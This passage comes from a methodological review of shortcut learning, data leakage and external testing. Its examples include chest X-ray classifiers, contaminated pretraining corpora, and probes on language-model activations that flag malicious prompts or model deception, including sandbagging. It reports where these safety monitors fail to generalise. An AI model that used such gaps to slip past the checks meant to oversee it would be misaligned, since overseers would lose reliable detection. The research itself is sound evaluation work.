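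Even the lower score on outside data may have been too high, because the networks relied partly on the patient's position, which was related to the label in both datasets. DeGrave and colleagues also explain why a popular remedy, training a model to ignore the source, cannot work here. When every positive comes from one source and every negative from another, removing all information about the source also removes all information about the label.

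### Two tests at Stanford

Newer studies confirm that chest X-rays contain clues to their source, but differ on how badly models transfer. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a network to tell which of four public collections an image came from. Although they used only one X-ray view, the network was almost always right, with an F1 of 0.993. They also trained seven kinds of diagnostic network on each collection and tested them on all four. A DenseNet-161 trained on NIH's images had an AUC of 0.921 on NIH's test images but 0.516 on Stanford's, which is little better than guessing.

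Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained a closely related network on the same NIH collection. Its AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford, on the eight findings the two datasets shared. In Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings.

Differences between the hospitals therefore cannot fully explain the fall to 0.516. The two studies also used different training methods, X-ray views and labels. Chapagai and colleagues used Stanford images that several radiologists had labelled by consensus, whereas Rafferty and Rajan used labels that software had extracted from written reports. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 of these Stanford labels, and each agreed with only about half. Chapagai and colleagues think cleaner labels may also explain the higher score in Hanoi.

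The network still ranked cases of fluid in the lungs well at Stanford, but it was not ready to use there. With the decision thresholds chosen at NIH, the share of these cases it detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8%.

Developers often look for shortcuts using heatmaps of influential image regions. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heatmaps could identify individual errors at a new hospital. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and added that measure to an error detector based on the model's confidence. The addition never raised the detector's AUC by more than 0.011, and it lowered the AUC for one network in Hanoi. A heatmap centred on the chest is therefore weak evidence that a model is free of shortcuts.

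Shortcuts can also arise when both classes come from one hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues in which a network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Other hospitals use drains too, so an external test might not expose this shortcut. The network would be less reliable for untreated patients, who still need a diagnosis.

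### Malicious prompts from 18 datasets

Companies use classifiers to screen the prompts that people send to language models. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested whether such classifiers recognise malicious prompts from a dataset they have never seen. Fomin pooled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts ranged from direct requests for harmful material to instructions hidden in documents that a model might read. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format, which left 17 for testing. Six contained only malicious prompts, five contained only benign prompts and six contained both.

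The classifiers were simple models called probes. Their input was a language model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes the prompt. The main probe was a logistic regression on activations from Llama-3.1-8B, with an AUC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation.

A classifier could achieve much of that score without using the text of the prompts. The published class counts imply that ranking prompts only by the share of malicious prompts in their source dataset would give an AUC of about 0.97. The probe could have relied on the source dataset too, because a second classifier identified it from the language model's internal features with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

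Fomin therefore used a leave-one-dataset-out test, training the probe on all but one dataset, testing it on the one left out, and repeating this for each dataset. Combining the scores from all the held-out datasets gave an AUC of 0.912. Probes on three other language models showed the same pattern.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
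| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points, although the rounded scores for the smallest model differ by 16.9. Pooling the scores may itself contribute to the gap, because a different probe scores each held-out dataset, and 0.6 from one probe need not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across the held-out datasets. An AUC calculated across all 17 datasets penalises such differences, even if each probe ranks the prompts within its own held-out dataset well.

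The results for single datasets do not have this problem, and they varied widely. Six datasets came with an official test set, which allowed a comparison of accuracy with and without the rest of the dataset in training, though the two figures for each dataset come from different samples of its prompts. Without that data, accuracy fell from 94.5% to 69.1% on the worst of the six, but only from 97.9% to 96.7% on the best. The probe caught 90.8% of one held-out collection of harmful requests and 42.8% of another. Results also depended on the language model. The detection rate for one dataset of hidden instructions was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and 0% with Qwen-3.5-2B.

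### Which features depend on one dataset

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained another probe on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that re-expresses a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one prompt, which makes them easier to interpret. The probe gives each feature *j* a coefficient *w*, and its retention is

r(j) = the smallest value, over all datasets *i*, of [ *w*(j) when trained without dataset *i* ] / [ *w*(j) when trained on every dataset ]

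Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2.0 in the full probe, 1.9 without one dataset and 0.3 without another. If no other dataset makes a larger difference, its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15, so most of its weight depends on a single dataset. Negative retention means the feature counts towards the opposite class when that dataset is left out.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share fell to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rose to 56% with 0.7. Six of the 14 Llama shortcuts were at least 1.5 times as likely to be active on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so a simple comparison of the two classes would have missed them.

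A feature can have low retention without being spurious. For example, if only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly identifies that attack will lose its weight when the dataset is removed. The measure shows which features depend on one dataset, but someone still has to examine what those features respond to.

Removing the 14 features lowered the average AUC on the mixed datasets only from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

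### The duplicate audit and seven remedies

An audit found that 10.5% of prompts had an exact copy in another dataset. All of them were benign prompts shared between wholly benign datasets. Fomin writes that leave-one-dataset-out testing eliminates the resulting leakage, but when one benign dataset is held out, copies of its prompts in the others stay in the training data. Scores on held-out benign datasets may therefore be slightly too high, which fits Fomin's expectation that removing duplicates would widen the gap.

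Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in overall leave-one-dataset-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Train against an adversary that tries to identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give prompts from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| The same, with a milder weighting | −0.5 |
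| Give each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Set the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. The search was not exhaustive, and the adversarial method's results were unstable across runs, so a better version may exist.

Removing the 16 dataset-identifying directions was the most informative attempt. It improved accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of hidden instructions and reduced it by 34.4 points on another. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The dataset-identifying directions also held 9.2% of the probe's weight, compared with the 0.4% expected by chance. Information about the source and information about malice therefore seem to overlap. The problem is milder than in the COVID-19 data, where removing one would have removed the other completely.

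### New datasets can bring new attacks

Shortcuts are only one possible reason for the gap. A held-out dataset may contain a kind of attack that appears nowhere else, and a probe could fail on it even if it had learned nothing spurious. The dataset's creators may also have defined "malicious" differently. Two published detectors of prompt injection (attempts to hijack a model's instructions) illustrate this second problem. One flagged none of the direct requests for harmful material, possibly because its definition of the task was narrower and such requests contain no hijacking attempt. The other caught 99.8% of these requests but also flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

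The gap averaged 12.5 points across five of the mixed datasets, excluding one that was 95% malicious. Recognising the source dataset cannot fully explain this. In a dataset that is half malicious, knowing the source gives an accuracy of only 50%, so that shortcut alone should have produced only a small gap. Something else must have contributed, such as a format that only the malicious prompts in a dataset share, a local labelling convention or an unfamiliar kind of attack.

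Fomin also held out every dataset of one kind at once, so that the probe had no examples of that kind.

| Kind of prompt | Accuracy, one dataset held out | Accuracy, whole kind held out |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 71.1% | 44.6% |
| Attempts to get around safety training | 70.8% | 69.8% |
| Instructions hidden in other material | 62.3% | 61.6% |
| Benign | 94.2% | 90.5% |

For direct harmful requests, a second dataset of the same kind helped a great deal, so unfamiliar content can lower the score. For the two other kinds of attack, related datasets made almost no difference. The results fit two explanations. The datasets may contain quite different attacks despite belonging to one category, or differences in format may have stopped the probe from applying what it had learned.

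An experiment like the one with engineered pneumonia rates could help separate these explanations. Researchers could write benign prompts in the format of each malicious dataset, add them to the training data and repeat the test. If scores on held-out datasets rose while the attacks stayed the same, the link between format and label would have caused at least that much of the gap.

### Probes that detect deception

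Researchers also train probes to detect when a language model is being deceptive, often on data from a few prompt templates. In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a small model's honest and false answers to 12 questions in each of the subjects geography, science and history. A probe trained on one subject had an AUC of 1.000 on each of the other two.

All the false answers came from prompts that began with the same role-play instruction, while the honest answers came from short, direct questions. A program that only checked for the instruction would also have scored 1.000 on every subject. Nyoma acknowledges this and says it would be stricter to train on one format and test on another.

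A later part of the paper reports such a test. It uses a second format, in which the model has to bluff to win a game, and represents activations so that they can be compared across families of language models. Probes tested on a different family had a mean AUC of 0.933 when the format stayed the same and 0.821 when it changed. Probes tested on the same family but a different format scored 0.873. The probes seem to have learned something the formats share, but the perfect scores depended on the template.

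Prompt length is another possible clue, since the lying prompts were longer. Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length and repeated the test between families without changing the format. Probes still transferred between two of the families, with AUCs of 0.87 to 0.90. But when a probe trained on one of these was tested on the third family, its AUC fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning it ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. The padding had an unusually strong effect on that family's activations, and Nyoma leaves the question unresolved.

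*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect perfect transfer between subjects. Its probes learn from pairs of examples in which the model makes the same factual statement, once when told to be honest and once when told to be deceptive. Across 2,000 probes trained with different instructions, facts and technical settings, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUC and the choice of facts only 2.5%. Testing a probe on a new subject therefore changes something that has little effect on AUC.

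Changing the type of deception mattered much more. On ten datasets covering different types, a probe with standard instructions had a mean AUC of 0.689, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this is optimistic because the researchers made the choice using the same results. When they chose the best of 16 probes on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance. Matching probes to types of deception therefore seems to help, though by less than the increase to 0.797.

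A low score on a new type could mean that its signs are absent from the activations, or that the probe learned the wrong signs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) gives evidence for the second explanation. Its probe, trained on role-play scenarios, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on a dataset of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Probes trained directly on those three datasets scored between 0.869 and 0.950 using only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most, so those directions contained the necessary information.

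Yoo and Skapars then looked for a few of these directions that would transfer. A role-play probe restricted to the best 8 to 15 came close to the probes trained on the target data, but finding those directions required labels from the target datasets. As an alternative, they asked a language model to describe each direction and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. This raised the lower insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, but the sandbagging score only from 0.606 to 0.662. The directions with the most weight in the original probe seemed to reflect surface features of the role-play data. Yoo and Skapars inferred this from examples and did not test it by altering the model's activations.

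Other researchers are using more varied data. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four sets of lies that differ in what the model lies about and why. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Nineteen of the families were made by adding follow-up questions to existing datasets, so these could share traces of that process. Holding out a family made in a different way would test generalisation better than holding out one of the 19.

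### Checking for clues

Developers can begin by training a partial-input baseline, a model that uses only a part of the input that should not be enough to determine the label. It could use only the area outside the lungs in an X-ray, only the length or template of a prompt, or only the drug in a drug-protein pair. A high score shows that the label is predictable without the content that is supposed to matter.

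This check is especially useful for artificial negatives. Suppose the positive pairs contain known drugs and the negative pairs contain molecules from a supplier's catalogue. A model given only the molecules could separate the classes by learning what drugs tend to look like. Giving each drug as many negative pairs as positive ones removes this clue, as in the balanced test of Ahmadian and colleagues.

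*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) applies a similar idea to image quality. It uses networks designed to detect one property, such as sharpness or contrast, and checks whether that property separates the classes. Sharpness and contrast both separated the classes in COVIDx, an early public COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A negative result rules out only the clue tested. Removing the irrelevant part of the input does not guarantee a fair test either. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), networks could still use source-specific clues after the researchers cropped the images to the lungs.

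Developers can next train a classifier to predict the source of each entry. They should do this separately within each class, because the classifier might otherwise distinguish a wholly malicious dataset from a wholly benign one by detecting malice, which is what the predictor is supposed to do. If it can tell the sources apart among benign prompts alone, it must be using some other difference between them.

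Recognisable sources are a problem mainly when they also predict the label. To check this, developers can rank entries by the share of positives in their source and calculate the AUC, as in the pneumonia and prompt examples. If every source has the same share of positives, the AUC is 0.5, however easy the sources are to recognise. If the AUC is high, the predictor's score within each source is more informative than its score on the combined data.

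Holding out whole sources tests whether the predictor works without familiar source clues. Developers should hold out datasets with a common origin together, after removing any copies of their entries from the training data. They should also report results for each source separately. AUC can't be calculated for a source with only one class, but developers can report how many positives the predictor catches if the entries are all positive, or how many false alarms it raises if they are all negative.

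The most direct solution is to collect both classes from the same places, in the same period, with the same equipment and processing. Coming from the same region is not enough. In the Valencia data, the negative images came from one hospital and the positives from a wider group of hospitals at a different time. Networks trained on these images also scored well on internal tests but poorly on data from elsewhere. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that adding more data does not necessarily help.

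If developers cannot collect new data, they can sample the existing data so that each source has the same share of positives, as in the balanced pneumonia cohort. This discards data and does not work when a source has only one class. It also leaves clues that occur within a source, such as chest drains. For those, developers can compare scores on positive cases with and without the clue, using the same negative cases both times.

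## Overlap hidden in pretrained models

Developers now build many predictors on a pretrained model, which is already fitted to a large general collection such as web pages, captioned images or protein structures. They may fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset for their own task, or fit a small classifier to its internal features. Either way, removing the overlap between their own training data and the test set doesn't remove any overlap with the pretraining data, which could contain the entire test set.

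The effect on the score depends on what the pretraining data contained.

| Pretraining data contained | Example | Possible effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| The test inputs with their labels | A survey table that includes the column to be predicted | The model can recall the answers, so the score may approach 100% even if the model is useless on new cases |
| The test inputs without their labels | The structure of a protein, but not how tightly any drug binds to it | The model cannot recall the answers, but it may represent these inputs better than new ones, so the score may be somewhat too high |
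| Only other data of the same kind | Other sketches, when the test is meant to show whether a model can go from photographs to sketches | The score can be a fair estimate for new data of that kind, but it does not support a claim of out-of-distribution generalisation |

### Test rows in a corpus of tables

Tabular language models turn each row of a table into text and predict a missing value. One such model, Tabula-8B, is a version of the language model Llama 3-8B trained further on T4, a corpus of about 4 million tables from web pages and code repositories. Its developers reported that it beat standard methods by 5 to 15 percentage points when given a few examples of a new task. They acknowledged that up to a third of their benchmark tables might occur in T4, but expected this to have little effect.

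Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, retested Tabula-8B on 165 datasets, then searched its training data, T4, for rows from the datasets where it scored highest. All 753 rows of one dataset, about women's participation in the US labour force, were in T4 with their labels. Some columns had different names, such as "k618" instead of "kids618", so a search that required the names to match could have missed them. Tabula-8B was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 56.8% for always giving the more common answer. Since the model had trained on every answer, its accuracy is no evidence that it could make predictions about other women.

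Other leaks were harder to interpret. In five datasets of stock and cryptocurrency prices, the task was to predict which of four ranges the closing price fell into. T4 contained test records with their closing prices, some of them in four places. But the inputs also included an adjusted closing price that was often almost identical to the closing price, so a model could have scored well without memorising anything.

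A dataset of exercise sessions had no matching rows in T4. The task was to predict the day of the week of each session from inputs that included the date. Unrelated tables in T4 had 844 records that paired one test date, 30 November 2021, with "Tuesday". Searching for copies of test rows cannot detect this kind of leak.

Eight of the ten highest-scoring datasets had some form of contamination. Gorla and Puduppully did not search the low-scoring datasets in the same way, so this count alone cannot show that contamination raised the scores.

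Their main conclusions depend on the leaks to very different degrees. Tabula-8B was weak on most ordinary classification tasks. Its median improvement over always choosing the most common class was 2.5 percentage points on tasks with two classes and −0.3 on tasks with more than two. Leaks can't explain this weakness, because they would normally make a model look better.

Gorla and Puduppully also conclude that most of Tabula-8B's gain over Llama came from learning to follow instructions. To test this, they trained a second copy of Llama on general instructions that included no tables. Across 119 classification datasets, mean accuracy was 47.7% for the original Llama, 58.6% for the instruction-trained copy and 63.5% for Tabula-8B. Instruction training could therefore account for 69% of the gain. Leaving out five contaminated datasets raised this share only to 73%.

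The leaks matter much more to the conclusion about tasks with four numerical ranges. After the instruction-trained copy had also practised the answer format, Tabula-8B still led by an average of 8.2 points on 26 datasets. It led by 17.9 points on the 12 financial datasets and trailed by 0.1 on the other 14. Gorla and Puduppully attribute the remaining lead to contamination, which is plausible, but financial tables also differ in other ways, such as having a near-copy of the answer among the inputs. No one showed that the other 14 datasets were free of leaks, either. Retraining Tabula-8B without the leaked tables would test this explanation more directly.

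### Shared patients and shared hospitals

Most public benchmarks for models that answer questions about pathology slides draw on one source, The Cancer Genome Atlas, and so do the corpora used to train the models. WSI-VQA's own training and test sets share no patients, but the training set of WSI-Bench contains every patient in WSI-VQA's test set. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* also found that every institution that supplied slides for WSI-VQA's test set had supplied slides for its training set. Test results for a model trained only on that training set could therefore support a claim about new patients at the same institutions, but not about new institutions.

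Slides carry traces of the institution they came from, because institutions stain and scan them differently. The audit examined two pretrained encoders, networks that turn a slide into a list of numbers. A simple classifier could identify the institution from those numbers, with an average AUC of 0.955 for one encoder and 0.980 for the other. One training corpus, SlideInstruction+, shared no patients with any of the four benchmarks in the audit, but it included 10–11% of the institutions in three of them.

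The audit estimated the effect on scores using WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, and SlideBench, a benchmark with both familiar and unfamiliar patients. Accuracy was higher for familiar patients in all four subsets, by 3.4 to 7.5 percentage points. These gaps are imprecise. The largest gap depends on only 14 items from unfamiliar patients, and even in the largest subset, which has 58 such items, the standard error is more than six points. The subsets also overlap, since one covers endometrial cancer and another combines endometrial with colon cancer, so the four positive gaps are weaker evidence than four independent results.

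Comparing published scores is even less informative, because the models differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of overlap. The highest reported accuracies on SlideBench came from models whose training data included more than 90% of the benchmark's patients. But PathGen-LLaVA, whose training data included 94.3% of them, scored only 46.5%, while SlideChat scored 81.2% with no patients in common.

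The audit covers only the stage where a model learns from questions and answers about slides. Developers often use encoders that someone else pretrained on an undisclosed collection. The encoder may therefore have trained on the test slides, though without the questions or labels.

### Familiar proteins with unknown affinities

Boltz-2 predicts the structure of a protein with a ligand and how tightly the two bind. In *Towards Precision Protein-Ligand Affinity Prediction Benchmark*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested it on DAVIS-complete, a dataset of binding measurements for 72 ligands and several hundred kinases, which are proteins that many cancer drugs target. They left the main structural part of Boltz-2 unchanged and retrained only the part that predicts binding strength, using DAVIS training data. They then checked how much of DAVIS-complete was in the structural training data, which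 came mainly from the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of measured structures.

| | In DAVIS-complete | Also in Boltz-2's PDB training data |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins | 444 | 246 (55%) |
| Ligands | 72 | 47 (65%) |
| Protein–ligand pairs | 31,824 | 119 (0.4%) |

A PDB structure shows where a ligand sits on a protein but not how strongly it binds, so a model pretrained on these structures has mainly seen inputs without labels.

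The strictest split in the study kept proteins and ligands similar to those in the test set out of the DAVIS training data. On that split, Boltz-2's predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.58, compared with 0.28 for the next best model. Wu and colleagues warn that such scores are probably too high, because the structural part of the model may have been trained on proteins or ligands that were withheld from the retrained part.

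The size of the inflation is unknown. Only 119 pairs are shared, so recalling whole complexes cannot explain much of Boltz-2's lead, but training on the individual proteins and ligands might. By these counts, up to 4,950 pairs (198 proteins × 25 ligands) have neither member in the PDB training data. Scoring these pairs separately, with the same split, would be a fairer test, though still a lenient one, because Wu and colleagues counted only identical proteins and ligands as shared, and many kinases closely resemble one another.

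### Structures released after the training cutoff

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its developers added no more training data. As with PDBbind, entries published after a cutoff can closely resemble earlier ones. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) measured this resemblance with Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of 2,600 protein–ligand complexes released after 30 September 2021. The paper tested four cofolding models with that cutoff: AlphaFold3, Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1. Cofolding models predict the shape of a protein and the position of a ligand together.

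For each test complex, the researchers looked for the most similar complex in the training data. They scored similarity from 0 to 100 by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligands' shapes, chemical features and positions. A high score therefore requires a similar ligand position in a similar pocket.

All four models did better on complexes that resembled their training data. In *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026), AlphaFold3 succeeded on 28.9% of the 90 ligands with a similarity below 20, and Protenix on 21.1%. *Pearl* (2025), which introduces a competing model, reports a success rate of 74.4% for AlphaFold3 on the whole benchmark. The studies selected and scored predictions differently, so the comparison is only approximate.

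An overall average hides this weakness because most of the test complexes resemble those in the training data. A version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark hosted on Polaris has 2,073 complexes. About 71% have a similarity to the training data above 50, and only 76 score from 0 to 20.

Škrinjar and colleagues found the same pattern when they kept only one complex from each group of similar ones, and in pockets of different sizes. The models usually found the right pocket even when they put the ligand in the wrong position. In the band from 30 to 40, the protein in the closest training complex shared, on average, more than 60% of its sequence with the test protein. The main difficulty therefore seems to be an unfamiliar ligand position in an otherwise familiar protein. Common filters, such as a limit of 40% sequence identity or 85% fingerprint similarity, miss many close matches of this kind.

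Boltz-2's later training cutoff, June 2023, added more than 25,000 PDB entries. This gave more of the test complexes a close match in the training data, but accuracy on unfamiliar complexes did not appear to improve.

A test on unpublished data seems at first to contradict these findings. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026) used 551 structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, of which 489 were clear enough to score. AlphaFold3 and Chai-1 placed about 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of the measured position, Boltz-2 placed 53%, and a conventional docking program placed 40%. AlphaFold3's accuracy was not meaningfully related to how chemically similar a ligand was to those available before the cutoff.

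The two studies are compatible. As many as 326 of the group's earlier Mac1 ligands were public before the models' cutoffs, and the test ligands all bind in the same pocket. Kim and colleagues also compared only the chemical structures of the ligands, whereas the Runs N' Poses score includes their positions. Chemically different molecules can sit in a pocket in much the same way. The Mac1 result is therefore good evidence that the models can place new ligands in a well-studied pocket, but not evidence about new pockets. The models also performed poorly when the protein took an unusual shape. AlphaFold3 correctly predicted 4 of 19 cases of one alternative shape and none of 20 cases of another.

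### Near-copies of sketches and other sketches

CLIP learns to match images with captions. It can classify an image by choosing the closest match among phrases such as "a photo of a dog". Researchers built test sets such as ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R from sketches, paintings and other renditions so that they would differ from the photographs in ImageNet, long the standard training collection. CLIP does much better on these test sets than models trained on ImageNet. But its training images come from the web, where sketches are common and have captions that can act as labels.

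Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether near-duplicates explained CLIP's success. They found that LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images. They then trained CLIP from scratch on about 200 million images, with and without the images that were more similar to a test image than any ImageNet image was.

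Removing 8.3 million training images that were very similar to test images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. Doing the same for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On four other test sets, the relative change was less than 1%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches. Very similar images therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

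The experiment also illustrates the earlier point that scores can differ between similarity bands for reasons other than similarity. Before any similar images were removed, CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of sketches that had duplicates in LAION, but only 35% of those with no similar image. Removing the similar images lowered overall accuracy by only 5.4 points. Sketches with many lookalikes may be more typical and easier to recognise anyway. The same could be true of some familiar complexes in Runs N' Poses, since Škrinjar and colleagues did not retrain the models without them.

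Removing near-copies of test sketches still left many other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that renditions, such as sketches, made up at least 6.4% of the data left after the earlier study removed images similar to those in any of its test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand and used part of this sample to train classifiers to separate photographs from renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images confidently classified as photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, because some of the supposed renditions were photographs.

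| Training data (57 million images) | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained only on photographs was less than half as accurate on renditions as the model trained on a random sample, but slightly more accurate on photographs. The random sample also contained many ambiguous images, such as collages, which might have helped. But a mixture of photographs and renditions without ambiguous images did just as well, so the renditions appear to explain the difference. The relative drop was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On the original, uncleaned test sets, the model trained only on photographs scored 22.0% on renditions, so stray photographs in those sets had hidden part of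 the drop.

CLIP's score on sketches is therefore a reasonable guide to how well it will recognise new sketches like those on the web, but poor evidence that a model can learn from photographs to recognise sketches.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search the pretraining corpus | That particular test entries were in training | Finding nothing does not prove that the entries were absent |
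| Use data created after the cutoff | That the exact entries were not in training | New entries may closely resemble old ones |
| Use an unpublished collection | That outside developers had no access to the entries or labels | The collection may be narrow, and publishing it makes it available for training |
| Retrain on filtered data | How much the overlap contributed to the score | It requires the corpus and a great deal of computing, and the score describes a different model |

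Searching the pretraining corpus often takes the least effort, but it is possible only if the developers release or describe the corpus. Tabula-8B's developers had released theirs, T4, so Gorla and Puduppully could examine it, though they could not search it exhaustively.

Anyone relying on a cutoff needs to check whether it refers to the date a structure was deposited in the PDB or the date it was released, which can be much later. *BioEmu2* (2026) excluded 584 Runs N' Poses systems because their structures had been deposited by the cutoff but released after it. A developer who selected training data by deposit date could have included them.

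Tests based on cutoffs also shrink as developers train new models on more recent data. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) used a cutoff of June 2023, which left 702 structures from Runs N' Poses. Škrinjar and colleagues observe that unfamiliar complexes become especially scarce, because the growing archive contains relatives of more of them. A predictor's relevant cutoff is the latest among all its pretrained parts.

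Unpublished collections avoid the problem of public copies, but may cover only one protein or hospital. They also need the same similarity checks as any other outside dataset. The pathology audit recommends keeping part of each benchmark private, running submitted models on an isolated server and limiting the number of submissions. This lets researchers reuse the private part without giving developers the data.

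Retraining is the only one of the four that directly measures the effect of overlap. It applies CleanSplit's approach to pretraining. Even the small version of CLIP took several days to train on a machine with four or eight specialised processors, and the largest models would need far more. A smaller version can be a useful substitute if the effect stays stable as the training set grows, as it did in the CLIP experiments.

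### When the corpus is secret

If the pretraining corpus is secret and the test data was public before the cutoff, developers can't claim zero overlap for the whole model. They can say, for example, that no patient appears in both the fine-tuning and test data, but that overlap with the pretraining data is unknown. Gorla and Puduppully recommend assuming that widely copied datasets, such as stock prices and popular competition data, are contaminated unless evidence shows otherwise. Data created after the cutoff supports a stronger claim if the developer's stated date is correct and covers any later updates to the model.

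Tests of a model's behaviour can sometimes reveal memorisation without access to the corpus. Gorla and Puduppully cite a 2024 study by Bordt and colleagues, which found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had memorised several popular tables word for word. Accuracy fell by six percentage points when the researchers altered the data to disrupt recall. Such a drop can be good evidence of memorisation if the altered task is no harder. It is less informative if accuracy doesn't drop, because a model might still recognise the altered rows.

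The pathology audit suggests testing whether a simple classifier can recognise patients from an encoder's output. The classifier matched 14.0% of slides to the right patient with one encoder and 20.3% with the other, 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. This shows that the encoder's output can be used to identify patients, but not that those patients were in its pretraining data, because an encoder may produce similar output for two slides from one patient even if it was trained on neither.

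Comparisons can be more reliable than absolute scores. If two predictors use the same pretrained model, any overlap between its corpus and the test set affects both, so the difference between their scores may depend on the overlap less than either score does. Gorla and Puduppully's comparison had this advantage because both of their trained models started from the same version of Llama. Overlap could still bias such a comparison, since one method of fine-tuning may be better than another at drawing out memorised answers.

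The pathology audit proposes that anyone claiming generalisation to new data should disclose every training corpus, including those used for the encoder. They should also report the share of test patients and institutions that appear in each corpus, and give separate scores for cases with and without overlap. A company that will not release its corpus could still run the search itself and publish the counts and separate scores. Outsiders would have to trust the search, but they would learn more than from a single overall score.

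## Running the test and reporting it

Once developers have chosen an outside dataset and dealt with the overlap, the test itself can be quick. They run the finished model on every entry and compare its predictions with the labels. The result is easy to spoil, though, because anyone who sees a disappointing score will be tempted to adjust the model, the threshold or the list of excluded patients. The safest course is to settle these matters before seeing any predictions:

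1. Freeze the model, its preprocessing and its decision threshold.
2. Align the label definitions in the two datasets.
3. Write down the analysis and date it.
4. Run the model once on the outside data and save every prediction.
5. Report ranking, calibration and results at the threshold, overall and by subgroup.

### Before the first prediction

The BMJ's 2024 guide to external validation, by Riley and colleagues, says researchers testing a model must apply it as its developers originally specified, including the preprocessing. If the developers centred blood pressure by subtracting the training average of 130, the researchers should subtract 130 from the outside values too, even if the outside average is 140. Recalculating the average would hide a real difference between the populations. It would also require data from many patients, which a doctor making a prediction for one new patient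 may not have.

When a machine-learning model is available only as a software object or through a server, testers should record the version and date, since the owner may update the model. Before using the outside data, they can also run the frozen code on the internal test set to check that it reproduces the internal score. This catches simple errors, such as columns in the wrong order.

Aligning labels means deciding how each outside label corresponds to what the model predicts. If the model predicts death within 30 days and the outside dataset records only deaths in hospital, some patients who died at home will count as survivors. The testers may be able to fix this with death certificates. If not, they should state that the score measures agreement with a different outcome. Riley and colleagues also recommend checking that whoever determined the outcome did not know the model's input values,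 because that knowledge could influence the label.

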